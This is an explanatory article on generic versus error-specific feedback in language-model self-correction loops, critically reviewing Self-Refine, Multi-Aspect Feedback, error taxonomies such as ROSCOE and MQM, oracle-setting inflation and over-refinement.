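# Error-specific and generic feedback for correcting language models

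## What makes feedback generic or specific?

One way to correct a language model's mistake, such as a wrong sum or a citation of a source that does not exist, is to comment on its answer and ask for a new version. This feedback is generic if it identifies no particular error, as in "this is wrong, improve it", and error-specific if it tells the model what kind of error it made, and usually where. An error-specific comment may point to one line, name the kind of mistake it contains and supply the right figure.

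Error-specific feedback sometimes works better than generic feedback, but the experimental results conflict. This is partly because "specific" can mean several things, which researchers seldom vary one at a time.

### The refinement loop

Most of the experiments share one procedure, the refinement loop. A model receives a question, $x$, and writes a first answer, $y_0$. A critic examines the question and the answer and produces feedback, $f_0$. The critic can be a model, a person or a tool such as a calculator; the word covers whatever produces the feedback. A reviser, which is a model, then takes the question, the answer and the feedback and writes a new answer, $y_1$, which goes back to the critic. For round $t$:

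$f_t = C(x, y_t)$

$y_{t+1} = R(x, y_t, f_t)$

The cycle can run for a fixed number of rounds, until a critic finds nothing more to correct, or until an outside check accepts the answer. "Generic" and "specific" describe only the feedback, $f_t$, so in principle an experimenter can change the feedback and leave the rest of the loop unchanged.

*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey by Pan, Saxon and colleagues, compares the parts of the correction loop to a patient, a doctor who makes the diagnosis, and a treatment. One model can play all three parts. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model wrote, criticised and revised, and when revising it saw every draft and comment so far.

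Automated correction grew quickly from 2022. Many of the 2022 methods that Pan and colleagues list used a numerical score from a trained model to steer training or to guide an answer as it was being written. In 2023 the focus shifted to repairing finished answers, mostly with written comments from the model itself or from an outside source such as a program interpreter. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reviews a growing literature showing that models correct themselves poorly without outside feedback. Some researchers turned to training better critics; *Critique-RL* (2025) does this by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Others have begun to use the feedback to train the model itself, as in *Fisher-Informed Recalibration for Feedback-Based On-Policy Self-Distillation of LLMs* (2026).

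### From a verdict to a fix

A small example helps to keep the kinds of feedback apart. Pens come in boxes of 12; Maya buys 3 boxes and gives away 7 pens; her brother is 9. How many pens are left? Suppose a model answers in three lines:

- Line 1: 3 × 12 = 38
- Line 2: 38 − 7 = 31
- Line 3: 31 − 9 = 22

Line 1 contains an arithmetic error, because 3 × 12 is 36. Line 3 contains an irrelevant-information error, because the brother's age has no bearing on the number of pens. If the reviser corrects only the multiplication, the answer becomes 20. If it removes only the last subtraction, the answer becomes 31. It must do both to reach the correct answer, 29. When an experiment grades final answers, fixing only one error earns no credit, so a critic that reliably finds one kind of error can look useless.

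| What the feedback contains | Example | What the reviser still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| A request only | "Improve this answer." | Whether anything is wrong |
| A verdict | "The answer is wrong." | Where the errors are, what they are, how many |
| A score | "2 out of 5." | The same, with a hint of how bad things are |
| Location | "Check lines 1 and 3." | What is wrong with each line |
| Type | "One arithmetic error, one use of irrelevant information." | Which lines, and the right figures |
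| Explanation | "3 × 12 is not 38, and the brother's age does not change the number of pens." | The new calculation |
| A fix | "Write 36 in line 1, carry it through, delete line 3." | Next to nothing |

The last column is why the table has separate rows. Each kind of feedback does some of the work that the model would otherwise have to do. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* summarises an analysis by Li (2026) that splits self-correction into detecting that there is an error, locating it, and correcting it. A verdict handles detection, so the model still has to locate and correct the error. That may be enough for a model that is good at finding its own errors once it knows there are some, but a model that cannot do the multiplication may need the fix.

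*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) presents a similar loop in which one stage judges the answer, another finds the faulty step, and the last writes a new continuation from there. The model normally discards the reasoning from the first two stages when it backtracks. Passing that reasoning on nearly doubled the gain from self-correction for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, but smaller models struggled to use it. How much an explanation helps can therefore depend on the model revising the answer.

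A bare verdict, meaning feedback that says only whether the answer is right or wrong, should be classified separately from a request for a better answer. An experimenter can attach "improve this answer" to every answer, right or wrong, so the request gives the model no information about its work. "The answer is wrong", from a source that is usually right, gives the model good reason to reject the answer it has just given. Studies that treat both as "generic" therefore group uninformative feedback with useful feedback.

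A critic can name an error's type without its location, name its location without its type, or skip straight to the fix, so the rows are not cumulative. *Fisher-Informed Recalibration for Feedback-Based On-Policy Self-Distillation of LLMs* gives a sample message in which an automatic checker marks a model's answer, 6 × 7 = 40, incorrect and tells the model to replace 40 with 42. The message contains a verdict and a fix but no error type or reason, so a reviser could follow it without learning anything about how the model got 40.

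Whether a line contains an error can depend on what the critic is checking. Line 2 of the pens answer is correct as an equation but wrong as a count of Maya's pens. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) describes three common tasks for a critic model: judge the whole solution, find the first wrong step, or judge one step given the steps before it. A critic asked to find the first wrong step would report only line 1, and the brother's age would come up only in the next round, if there was one.

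Researchers also draw the line between generic and specific feedback in different places. Madaan and colleagues wanted feedback to be "specific", identifying the phrases to change, and "actionable", proposing a concrete step likely to help. Their example is "Avoid repeated calculations in the for loop". Its generic counterpart, "Improve the efficiency of the code", still identifies the quality to improve. In *Guiding Large Language Models to Post-Edit Machine Translation with Error Annotations*, Ki and Carpuat (2024) use a generic prompt that asks only for a better translation. A second version adds a score of 85 out of 100. The fine-grained version reports a major mistranslation at the German words "mit Gepäck versehen" ("provided with luggage"), where the English source describes some items as "bagged only". It gives the error's location, type and severity, but no explanation or fix.

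*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) uses three levels of feedback, modelled on what an impatient user might type: the correction itself, a hint at what is wrong ("I think the location is wrong"), or just "Nope". All of these studies compare more detailed feedback with less detailed feedback, but they differ in the kind of detail they add.

Education research addressed part of this question decades earlier. *Let Me Teach You* (Borges, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) borrows its division of feedback into verification (whether the answer is right) and elaboration (everything else). The paper further divides the content of feedback into the state of the learner's work, the target answer, instructions for the next attempt, and side information such as a clarification of the task. How finely a comment addresses the answer is a separate dimension.

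Their example is a vague answer about the 2024 European elections, which begins "More than 20 European countries voted". The general comment is that the answer lacks detail and should give the number of countries. The sentence-level comment is that the first sentence should give the number, 27. The word-level comment is to replace the opening words with 27. The finer comments contain more of the correct answer. If the word-level comment led to a better revision than the general one, it would be unclear whether precision had helped or the model had simply copied the 27.

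The framework is a proposal, and Borges and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested most of its dimensions on language models. They review several education studies, including Kluger and DeNisi (1996), which found that feedback worsened learners' performance in 38% of the cases it analysed. That result comes from people and may not apply to language models, but it is a reason not to assume that any feedback is better than none.

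### Who checks, and how many things at once

The source of feedback can be chosen separately from its content. Pan and colleagues distinguish a model's feedback on its own answer from external feedback, which can come from another model, a tool, a body of knowledge such as Wikipedia, or an automatic quality measure. People can also provide feedback, but they are slower and more expensive. Borges and colleagues point out that a language model has access to the source only if the text mentions it. For example, "3 × 12 is 36" is the same input to the reviser whether it came from a calculator or a teacher.

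The source of the feedback affects which errors the critic can find and how far the result should be trusted. A calculator that recomputes each line of the pens answer flags line 1 but accepts line 3, because 31 − 9 is 22. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends mechanical checks wherever they are possible, such as verifying arithmetic, checking constraints, checking formal proofs and replaying an AI agent's actions. But catching the error in the brother's age requires comparing the line with the question. A person can do that easily and another model probably can, but the model that wrote the answer may well misread the question the same way again.

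An experiment that compares a calculator's report with a model's own remark that the answer "could be better" changes both the source of the feedback and its content. If the calculator's report leads to better corrections, the reason may be that it is more specific or that it is correct.

Critics also differ in whether they look for everything at once. An aspect is one quality that a critic checks or scores separately from the others. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) puts four aspects (faithfulness, utility, coherence and factuality) into a single prompt, and the judging model scores each from 1 to 5. Nathani, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *MAF* (Multi-Aspect Feedback), instead give each error type its own checker, which may be a model or a tool. Similarly, in training, a reward model (a model that scores answers) can give one score for the whole answer or several separate scores.

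Checking each aspect of an answer separately does not by itself make feedback detailed. For the pens answer, two separate checkers might return "arithmetic: 1 out of 5" and "relevance: 2 out of 5". The reviser would then know the kinds of error but not which lines contain them. A single critic could also write a full account of both mistakes. In practice, separate checking and detailed comments tend to occur together, and a study that introduces both at once cannot separate their effects.

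### Where lists of error types come from

A critic needs a list of error types to tell a model which type it made. For reasoning, much of the field borrows from *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, at Meta AI, wanted to know whether automatic measures could detect faults in step-by-step solutions. To define these faults, they gave GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, problems in logic and common sense, then read its explanations and sorted the errors by hand into nine types.

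| Type | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Grammar | The wording is faulty or unconventional |
| Factuality | A detail about an object or a name does not match the problem |
| Hallucination | The solution brings in something absent from the problem that is irrelevant or wrong |
| Redundancy | The solution includes information, perhaps true, that the answer does not need |
| Repetition | A step restates an earlier one |
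| Missing step | The solution lacks something it needs to reach the answer |
| Coherency | Steps contradict each other or do not hang together |
| Commonsense | The model lacks general knowledge, such as that all ducks are birds |
| Arithmetic | A calculation is wrong |

Golovneva and colleagues then used the list to plant errors of known types in correct solutions. They also gave it to five expert annotators as a guide for judging solutions that models had written. The annotators judged both individual steps and whole solutions.

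By the 2000s, translation companies were already scoring work against standard lists of errors. One list had 25 types of error, and another, for car service manuals, had seven. Reviewers counted the errors and weighted them by severity, so that "recieve" for "receive" lowered the score less than a missing "not" in a critical instruction. But companies kept adapting the lists to their own needs, so the same translation might score 99% under one version and 93% under another.

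Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt (2014), in *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)*, tried to end this by merging the existing lists, along with the errors that automatic checking tools looked for, into one vocabulary of 114 types. The types form a tree, and users choose the branches they need. Mistranslation and omission, for instance, fall under accuracy, and a reviewer can use the broader label for an accuracy problem that fits neither. Lommel and colleagues also contrast analytic evaluation, which finds particular errors, with holistic evaluation, which gives the whole text a mark. Holistic marks are quicker to produce but don't identify specific errors for the translator to repair. Error reports and scores differ in much the same way in the refinement loop.

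The annotations researchers now take from MQM mark a span of text and label the error's type and severity. The official glossary, W3C's *MQM Terminology*, also lists root cause as one of an error's defining characteristics. A root cause would presumably help a reviser, but the example from Ki and Carpuat doesn't include one.

The error types in lists like these overlap, as the pens answer shows. The mistake in line 1 is arithmetic, but line 3 is harder to place among the nine types. Hallucination covers irrelevant information only if it is absent from the problem, and the question states the brother's age. Redundancy is the closest fit, though it usually means harmless extra material, and here the extra material changes the answer. The mistake could also be classed as a commonsense error, since the model has treated years as pens.

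Lee and Hockenmaier reduce the many criteria in use to four: whether a step is true to the question, whether it follows logically, whether its preconditions are in place, and whether it helps to reach the right answer. These criteria are not mutually exclusive. For example, the false statement that Einstein died in 1965 fails the first criterion if the question gives the year as 1955, and the second if earlier steps put his birth in 1879 and his age at death at 76. If both conditions hold, the statement fails both criteria.

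Terminology is also inconsistent. Some authors use "hallucination" for any nonsense and others only for claims that the source material does not support, while "faithfulness" can mean agreement with the question or an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. Lee and Hockenmaier replaced "groundedness" with "factuality" in the published version of their survey. *Filtered Reasoning Score* lowers the "factuality" score both for invented facts and for misreading the problem. Two studies that report results for "factuality errors" may therefore have counted different things.

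Human reviewers find finer error types harder to tell apart, and Lommel and colleagues advise using no more detail than the task needs. Locating an error is no easier than identifying its type. Ki and Carpuat compared spans marked by human annotators with those from xCOMET, an automatic tool, on 200 translations for each of three language pairs. The spans matched in 33 cases for English to German, 42 for English to Russian and 24 for Chinese to English. A reviser given a seemingly exact span by such a tool will often work on words that a human reviewer would not have marked.

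These lists are also never finished, because each is based on the texts its makers examined. When models began to answer mathematics questions by writing short programs, Nathani and colleagues had to add faulty program syntax and poor variable names to the ROSCOE types. Silva, Buchicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Data-driven Asian Adapted MQM Typology and Automation in Translation Quality Workflows*, proposed a new list for Asian languages to cover what MQM missed. W3C's *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group* lists updating the scheme for the effects of generative AI among its purposes. The nine ROSCOE types do not include toxic or biased content, which is one of the three main targets of correction in the survey by Pan and colleagues.

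This matters in practice because someone has to choose the types before the loop starts. Nathani and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, since a person must decide which checkers to run for each new kind of task. With checkers for arithmetic, grammar and missing steps, the revised pens answer would have 36 in line 1 but would still subtract the brother's nine years from the total.

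## How does multi-aspect feedback work, and what did its first test show?

Nathani and colleagues presented Multi-Aspect Feedback (MAF), with its separate checkers for different error types, as an improvement on the single-model loop of Self-Refine.

### The baseline: Self-Refine

Madaan and colleagues had already tested whether the feedback in Self-Refine needs to be specific. They ran three versions of the loop, in which the model revised after writing specific feedback, after writing generic feedback, or without any feedback. The tasks were to make programs run faster, rewrite reviews to express the opposite sentiment, and invent acronyms for titles.

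| Task | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster programs | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversed reviews | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Acronyms | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Each task has its own measure, so scores can be compared only within a row. Specific feedback scored highest on every task, but its lead over generic feedback was large only for reviews. The lead was 1.5 points on programs and 2.4 on acronyms. For acronyms, generic feedback scored 6 points higher than no feedback, and specific feedback scored 8.4 points higher than no feedback.

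Self-Refine raised ChatGPT's score on grade-school math problems by only 0.2 points. In 94% of cases, the model's feedback on its own solution was that everything looked good. Even a critic that can give specific feedback doesn't help with revision when it finds no errors.

Feedback can also help simply because it contains something the original request left out. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found this in another Self-Refine task, where the model must write sentences using all of 20 to 30 given concepts. The original prompt did not make clear that the model had to use every concept, and the feedback then pointed out the missing ones. In a rerun with the original prompt, coverage rose from 53.0% to 61.1% after self-correction. When Huang and colleagues asked for all the concepts at the start, the first answer covered 81.8%,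 and the same self-correction step lowered this to 75.1%.

*CriticGEC* (2026), a more recent comparison, found a much wider gap between detailed and minimal feedback. It tested Chinese grammar correction with one round of revision. Full explanations from a specially trained critic raised the reviser's score from 19.03 to 46.44, on a measure that penalises needless corrections more than missed errors. When the critic gave only a verdict, the reviser caught slightly more errors but made far more needless changes. Using a model that had not been trained as a critic gave worse results than using no critic.

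### The argument for several critics

Nathani and colleagues argued that a single critic will give vague feedback if it has to check for many types of error. Its prompt has to cover every type, and models at the time handled long prompts poorly. The researchers also expected that looking for every type at once would make the critic's comments worse. When they listed several types in one prompt, the feedback was good on the first few and much worse on the rest.

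The concern about length matters less now. The two models in the experiments, GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT, could handle only about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and each prompt had to fit worked examples as well as instructions. Current models accept prompts a hundred or more times longer, and a list of ten error types fills a page at most. The concern about divided attention doesn't depend on prompt length, and only a direct comparison of joint and separate checking can settle it.

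Nathani and colleagues do not make that comparison in their MAF experiments. Their baselines are the unaided model and Self-Refine, and neither is a single critic working from MAF's list of error types. They also give no figures for the decline they saw.

Self-Refine is also an odd stand-in for generic feedback, because its comments can be error-specific. In the sample prompt for mathematics, its critic goes through a program block by block and explains, for example, that a cup does not cost the same as a plate. Only the search is generic, since the critic is prompted to look for errors caused by "lack of understanding of the question" without a list of error types. The experiment therefore compares one broad search with several narrow ones, and both can produce detailed comments.

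### How one round works

MAF lists ten types of error, which are those of Golovneva and colleagues except grammar, plus the two for programs. Nathani and colleagues call each checker a module and label it eager or lazy. An eager module triggers a revision as soon as it finds a problem, whereas MAF uses comments from lazy modules only after all the lazy modules have finished.

Starting from an answer $y_t$ to a question $x$, a round goes as follows:

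1. An eager module $C_j$ checks the answer and produces feedback $f_j = C_j(x, y_t)$.
2. If $f_j$ reports a problem, the reviser rewrites the answer at once: $y_t \leftarrow R(x, y_t, f_j)$. The next eager module checks the new version.
3. After the last eager module, every lazy module checks the same version of the answer.
4. The program joins the lazy modules' complaints, each under the name of its error type, into one message, $F_t$.
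5. If $F_t$ contains anything, the reviser makes one combined revision, $y_{t+1} = R(x, y_t, F_t)$. Otherwise $y_{t+1} = y_t$.

For mathematics, the model writes its solution as a short Python program. A faulty solution to the pens problem might look like this:

```
boxes = 3
pens = boxes * 12
given = 7
brother = 9
result = pens - given - brother
```

Python does the multiplication, so the mistake that turned 3 × 12 into 38 cannot happen. MAF therefore needs no arithmetic module here. The program still subtracts the brother's age and returns 20 instead of 29.

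The syntax module, an ordinary Python interpreter, runs first and finds no errors because the program runs. The variable-naming module, also eager, might rename `brother` as `brother_age` and `given` as `pens_given_away`. Three lazy modules then check for redundancy, common sense and missing steps. The redundancy module should report that the answer does not need the brother's age, and the common-sense module might add that subtracting years from pens makes no sense. If the reviser follows either comment, it gets 29.

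Renaming has to be eager because other comments refer to variables by name. Suppose the naming module outputs a comment to rename `given` to `pens_given_away`, while another module, given the same version, outputs a comment to change the last line to `pens - given`. A reviser that follows both literally will rename the variable where the program defines it but use the old name in the last line, and the program will crash. If the reviser applies the renaming first, the later modules receive a program that contains only the new names.

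Lazy modules comment on an answer line by line, and most of the comments are just "looks good". A simple rule deletes those comments before the combined revision. Nathani and colleagues devised this filter for small open models such as LLaMA and Vicuna, which had little room for long prompts and often ignored the feedback. Shorter feedback distracted these models less, but they still couldn't revise their own solutions well enough, so all the reported results come from OpenAI's models.

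The paper describes MAF as combining models with external tools, and suggests calculators and knowledge graphs as possible modules. In the experiments, the interpreter was the only external tool. The other modules were OpenAI models, each given a prompt for one type of error and three worked examples. An interpreter catches programs that fail to run, so language models had to find mistakes of meaning, such as the one about the brother's age.

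### Revising at once or all together

Nathani and colleagues compared the two ways of revising by running MAF on 100 problems with every module eager, with every module lazy, and with the usual mixture. ChatGPT solved 73 problems before revision, 73 with all modules eager, 69 with all lazy and 78 with the mixture. GPT-3.5 solved 71 before revision, 66 with all eager, 66 with all lazy and 67 with the mixture. The mixture scored highest of the three versions for both models, but all three lowered GPT-3.5's score.

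Differences of a few problems mean little here, because repeating the experiment can shift the score by three points, more than many of the differences between the versions. Another of the paper's tests used the same mixture and the same model on 100 problems, and ChatGPT solved 79. When revision stopped at the first correct answer, the two tests gave scores of 81 and 84.

*ReFeed* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of a similar choice. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model revised summaries for faithfulness to the source, completeness and conciseness. Every method used the same feedback on the original summary, so only the way of revising changed. The average score was 66.9 before revision. Revising for one aspect after another raised it to 71.6 with a fresh prompt each time and 70.7 in one continuing conversation. Giving the model all the feedback in a single prompt raised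 it to 73.2.

Revising step by step also made the order of the aspects matter. In a further test with better feedback, the completeness score varied with that order by 7.9 points when each aspect had a fresh prompt, but by only 1.5 points when they shared one. The last aspect tended to do best, presumably because no later revision could undo its changes. Aspects can also conflict, since feedback on conciseness alone made summaries less complete. But feedback on completeness alone gave an average of 73.8, slightly better than feedback on all three.

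This favours lazy revision, at least for summaries. Unlike the sequential versions of Yun and colleagues, MAF's eager modules have the advantage of checking the latest version of the answer rather than relying on comments about an older one. That matters a great deal for variable names but probably less for the conciseness of a summary.

### The main results

Nathani and colleagues used four sets of problems. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and GSM-IC adds an irrelevant sentence to similar problems. In EntailmentBank, the task is to prove a conclusion from given statements, and people judged whether each proof worked. DROP contains questions about a passage, and answering them requires counting, comparing or working with dates.

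They ran each method in two settings. In the standard setting, MAF revised for two rounds and Self-Refine for four. In the oracle setting, both revised for up to four rounds, stopping as soon as the answer matched the known correct one. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | GSM-IC | GSM8K | EntailmentBank | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 76.2 | 69.2 | 56.1 | 72.3 |
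| with Self-Refine | 77.0 | 69.2 | 53.5 | 62.0 |
| with MAF | 77.4 | 69.8 | 54.5 | 66.2 |
| with Self-Refine, oracle | 87.0 | 77.4 | 54.5 | 77.5 |
| with MAF, oracle | 91.4 | 73.4 | 60.4 | 76.4 |
| ChatGPT alone | 72.0 | 71.8 | 60.4 | 70.7 |
| with Self-Refine | 76.0 | 74.6 | 65.8 | 45.5 |
| with MAF | 77.8 | 73.2 | 68.4 | 67.9 |
| with Self-Refine, oracle | 78.0 | 79.4 | 67.4 | 73.2 |
| with MAF, oracle | 82.8 | 76.6 | 71.7 | 72.7 |

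The abstract reports relative improvements of up to 20% in mathematical reasoning and up to 18% in logical entailment. Both figures match oracle results, in which GPT-3.5 rose from 76.2 to 91.4 on GSM-IC and ChatGPT rose from 60.4 to 71.7 on EntailmentBank. In the standard setting, the best relative gains on the same two datasets were about 8% and 13%. The version of the abstract in the conference's record of the paper by Nathani and colleagues omits the word "relative", so a reader could mistake the 20% for a gain of 20 percentage points.

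These gains are over the model's first answer. Comparing MAF with Self-Refine tests the case for separate critics more directly, and MAF's lead there is much smaller. On GSM-IC in the standard setting, MAF led by 0.4 points with GPT-3.5 and 1.8 with ChatGPT, or two and nine more problems solved out of 500. On GSM8K, it led by 0.6 points with GPT-3.5 and trailed by 1.4 with ChatGPT.

MAF's best standard result was with ChatGPT on EntailmentBank, where it scored 8 points higher than the first answer and 2.6 points higher than Self-Refine. The validation set has 187 proofs, so the lead over Self-Refine is about five proofs. With GPT-3.5, both methods lowered the score.

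In the oracle setting, MAF beat Self-Refine by 4 to 6 points on GSM-IC and EntailmentBank but lost on GSM8K and DROP with both models. The GSM8K result suggests that separate critics are not better at finding errors in general, since GSM-IC has the same kind of problems with an irrelevant sentence added.

### Why the oracle flatters a critic

Revision can fix wrong answers and spoil right ones. If $g$ is the share of all answers that go from wrong to right, and $h$ the share that go from right to wrong, then:

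$A_{\text{final}} = A_{\text{first}} + g - h$

With the oracle, $h$ is zero because the loop never revises a correct answer. A critic that reports errors in every answer then does no harm, and it gives the model more chances to reach the right answer. Nathani and colleagues observed that GPT-3.5 gave better feedback than ChatGPT when an answer contained an error, but often reported errors that did not exist. On GSM-IC, MAF raised the score by 15.2 points with the oracle and by 1.2 without it. The two extra rounds may explain some of that gap, but much of it probably comes from revisions that made correct answers wrong.

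Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern when one model reviewed its own answers. On GSM8K, two rounds of self-correction raised GPT-3.5's score from 75.9% to 84.3% with an oracle and lowered it to 74.7% without one. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the score rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the oracle and fell to 41.8% without it. When there are only a few options, a model that can keep answering until it is right will score well even if the feedback doesn't help. Huang and colleagues also point out that anyone who already has the correct answers has little reason to ask the model.

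The oracle setting is still useful for measuring how often a method can repair a wrong answer, which is why Nathani and colleagues said they used it, but the result has to be compared with simply trying again. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), who introduced GSM-IC in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, report that when a model answered each problem 20 times, at least one answer was correct for up to 99.7% of problems. An oracle could have picked out those answers without any feedback. A high oracle score on GSM-IC is therefore weak evidence of good feedback, though resampling would not necessarily have beaten MAF, which had fewer than 20 attempts and used different prompts.

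With the oracle, Self-Refine with GPT-3.5 scored 54.5 on EntailmentBank, below the 56.1 of the first answers. This is puzzling because a loop that leaves every correct answer alone can't lower the score. The human judges may have been inconsistent, or the oracle's judgments may have differed from theirs. Either way, differences of one or two points on EntailmentBank are hard to interpret.

### Which modules did the work?

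Nathani and colleagues removed one module at a time and ran ChatGPT on 100 GSM-IC problems. They kept the interpreter throughout, because the solutions were programs.

| Version | Standard | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 73 | – |
| Full MAF | 79 | 84 |
| Without variable naming | 79 | 83 |
| Without redundancy | 70 | 80 |
| Without common sense | 73 | 80 |
| Without missing step | 79 | 84 |

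Without the redundancy module, the score fell by nine problems, to three below ChatGPT's score alone. Removing the common-sense module eliminated the whole gain. The missing-step module made no difference in either setting, and the naming module mattered for at most one problem, though Nathani and colleagues value it for making programs easier to read.

They conclude that using error categories is "paramount" to the gain. A narrower reading fits better because of how Shi and colleagues built GSM-IC. They took 100 easy GSM8K problems and added one irrelevant sentence to each, filling in templates such as "The shoe size of [ROLE] is [NUMBER]". Varying the templates, names and numbers produced 58,052 versions. A module that looks for unnecessary information is therefore looking for what the designers added to every problem. The sample redundancy prompt even includes a worked example whose solution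 counts pieces of cake when the question asks about pizza.

This is good evidence that a critic helps when it looks for the error a model is likely to make. It is much weaker evidence that a critic helps on tasks where nobody knows in advance what that error will be. GSM-IC stands for Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context, so whoever chose MAF's modules for it could identify the right one from the benchmark's name.

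The redundancy module may also have made up for a missing instruction. Shi and colleagues found that adding "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" to the prompt improved results on GSM-IC, as did a worked example containing an irrelevant detail. The models they tested included the version of GPT-3.5 that Nathani and colleagues used. MAF's sample prompt for first answers contains no such instruction or example. As in the concepts task, a better first prompt might have produced part of the gain from feedback, but the experiment has no condition that would show how much.

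The 500 test problems also come from at most 100 originals, so they are less varied than 500 separate problems would be. Both models scored slightly or considerably higher on GSM-IC than on GSM8K, presumably because GSM-IC's original problems were easy. GSM-IC is therefore not clearly the harder dataset, although Nathani and colleagues chose it on that assumption.

Later work suggests that GSM-IC's distractions are mild by current standards. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tests Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on GSM-IC's hardest versions and describes even these distractors as easy. The models' accuracy hardly changed as they reasoned for longer, whereas Claude models did worse with longer reasoning on problems whose additions were more misleading. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), Yang, Huang and colleagues, who include two of MAF's creators,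 built a benchmark that precisely controls the irrelevant material. They found that this material still affected both the models' choice of reasoning steps and their arithmetic. A redundancy check may still be useful, but the 2023 scores are a poor guide to how much it would help now.

### The cost of extra critics

MAF uses more computation than Self-Refine. On a mathematics problem, each round of MAF includes checks by four language-model modules and up to three revisions: one after the syntax check, one after the naming check and one combined revision. Counting each check and each revision as one step, a round of MAF takes four to seven steps, compared with at most two for Self-Refine. Two rounds of MAF take up to 14 steps, and four rounds of Self-Refine take up to eight. In the oracle setting, where both methods had four rounds, MAF's maximum is 28.

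More steps give a method more chances to change a wrong answer, so MAF's lead on GSM-IC could come partly from the extra attempts. Huang and colleagues showed how much extra responses alone can help when they tested multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model criticise each other's answers. Debate with nine responses raised ChatGPT's score on GSM8K from 76.7% to 83.0%, but a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. Nathani and colleagues did not compare MAF with voting, although Shi and colleagues had already reported that voting improved every prompting method they tried on GSM-IC.

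### Over-refinement

On DROP, MAF and Self-Refine both made answers worse in the standard setting. MAF lowered GPT-3.5's score by 6.1 points and ChatGPT's by 2.8. Self-Refine lowered them by 10.3 and 25.2 (the paper prints the first figure as 8.3, but the scores it reports differ by 10.3). With the oracle, both methods improved on both models' first answers. The models could fix some wrong answers, but without the oracle they spoiled more right answers than they fixed wrong ones. Nathani and colleagues call this over-refining, where forcing a model to keep revising a good solution makes it worse.

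A loop with one critic can stop when that critic finds nothing to correct. Deciding when to stop is harder with several critics, because the missing-step module may find no error in one round, and then a revision prompted by another module may delete a necessary step in the next. Nathani and colleagues therefore fixed the number of rounds at two, which worked best. They ran Self-Refine for four rounds, as its creators had. If extra rounds make answers worse, this difference favours MAF and may have widened its lead in the standard setting.

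The wording of the prompts may also have widened the gap, especially on DROP. In the Self-Refine prompt they wrote for DROP, Nathani and colleagues told the critic that the answer contained an error and asked what it was. About 70% of the first answers were correct, so this was usually false. In the MAF prompts, they asked each module to check for a type of error and included at least one correct answer among the examples to discourage false alarms. The Self-Refine prompt's pressure to find fault may help explain why ChatGPT lost 25 points with that method, even though it was generally the more cautious critic of the two models.

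Neutral wording does not remove the problem entirely. Huang and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to assume that its answer "could be either correct or incorrect", and its score on GSM8K still fell from 91.5% to 88.0% after one round. With the same instruction, Llama-2's score fell from 62.0% to 43.5%. It fell less, to 58.0%, when the prompt asked Llama-2 to verify the answer and explain.

Over-refinement persists in models newer than those of 2023. In *Feedback Over Form* (2026), small models with one to three billion parameters revised computer programs, in most setups using error messages from running the code as feedback. When the models had to keep revising, almost every round broke more programs than it fixed. In one setup, the net loss was six problems in the first round and 22 in the third. With early stopping, which prevented revision of programs that were already correct, the number of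 solved problems rose with each round. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that a larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, gradually got worse as it revised its own reasoning, while majority voting over independent solutions improved steadily. The paper's explanation is that a wrong draft left in the prompt makes the next attempt more likely to repeat the same error.

More rounds do help in some tasks. *Reflective Reasoning for SQL Generation* (2026) reports that database queries became more accurate as more revisions were allowed. One 32-billion-parameter model improved from 72.4% to 89.5% accuracy in three rounds. Feedback that gave the location and category of an error led to more accurate queries than coarse feedback, though it needed slightly more rounds. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, and the paper recommends setting a moderate limit for each model and task.

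## Should a critic look for every kind of error at once?

Nathani and colleagues did not compare their separate checkers with a single critic using the same list. Other researchers have since done so with model judges, which score an answer against several criteria. A judge's prompt can contain all the criteria (joint checking) or only one, with a new call for each (separate checking). Both methods need a list of criteria, but a general critic has none and looks for anything wrong, so the case for it rests on different evidence.

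### One call or several

Early results favoured separate checking. Saha, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation*, asked models which of two chatbot answers to a writing question was better. In two versions of the test, the model first wrote its own criteria, such as relevance and clarity, and then applied them either in one call or in a separate call for each. A further version had no criteria. The model gave an overall verdict several times, using as many calls as separate checking did, and the majority won. These are the results for Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta:

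| Method | Agreement with people | Verdicts that changed when the two answers swapped places |
|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict | 0.43 | 52% |
| All criteria in one call | 0.43 | 43% |
| Majority of repeated overall verdicts | 0.52 | 36% |
| One call per criterion | 0.55 | 17% |

Separate calls raised agreement with people by 0.12 over a joint call, but repeating the same broad question achieved three-quarters of that gain. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from the extra attempts. They explain less of the fall in order effects, which was much larger with separate criteria than with repetition. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, gained little from the method, with agreement rising from 0.59 to 0.62 and sensitivity to order hardly changing.

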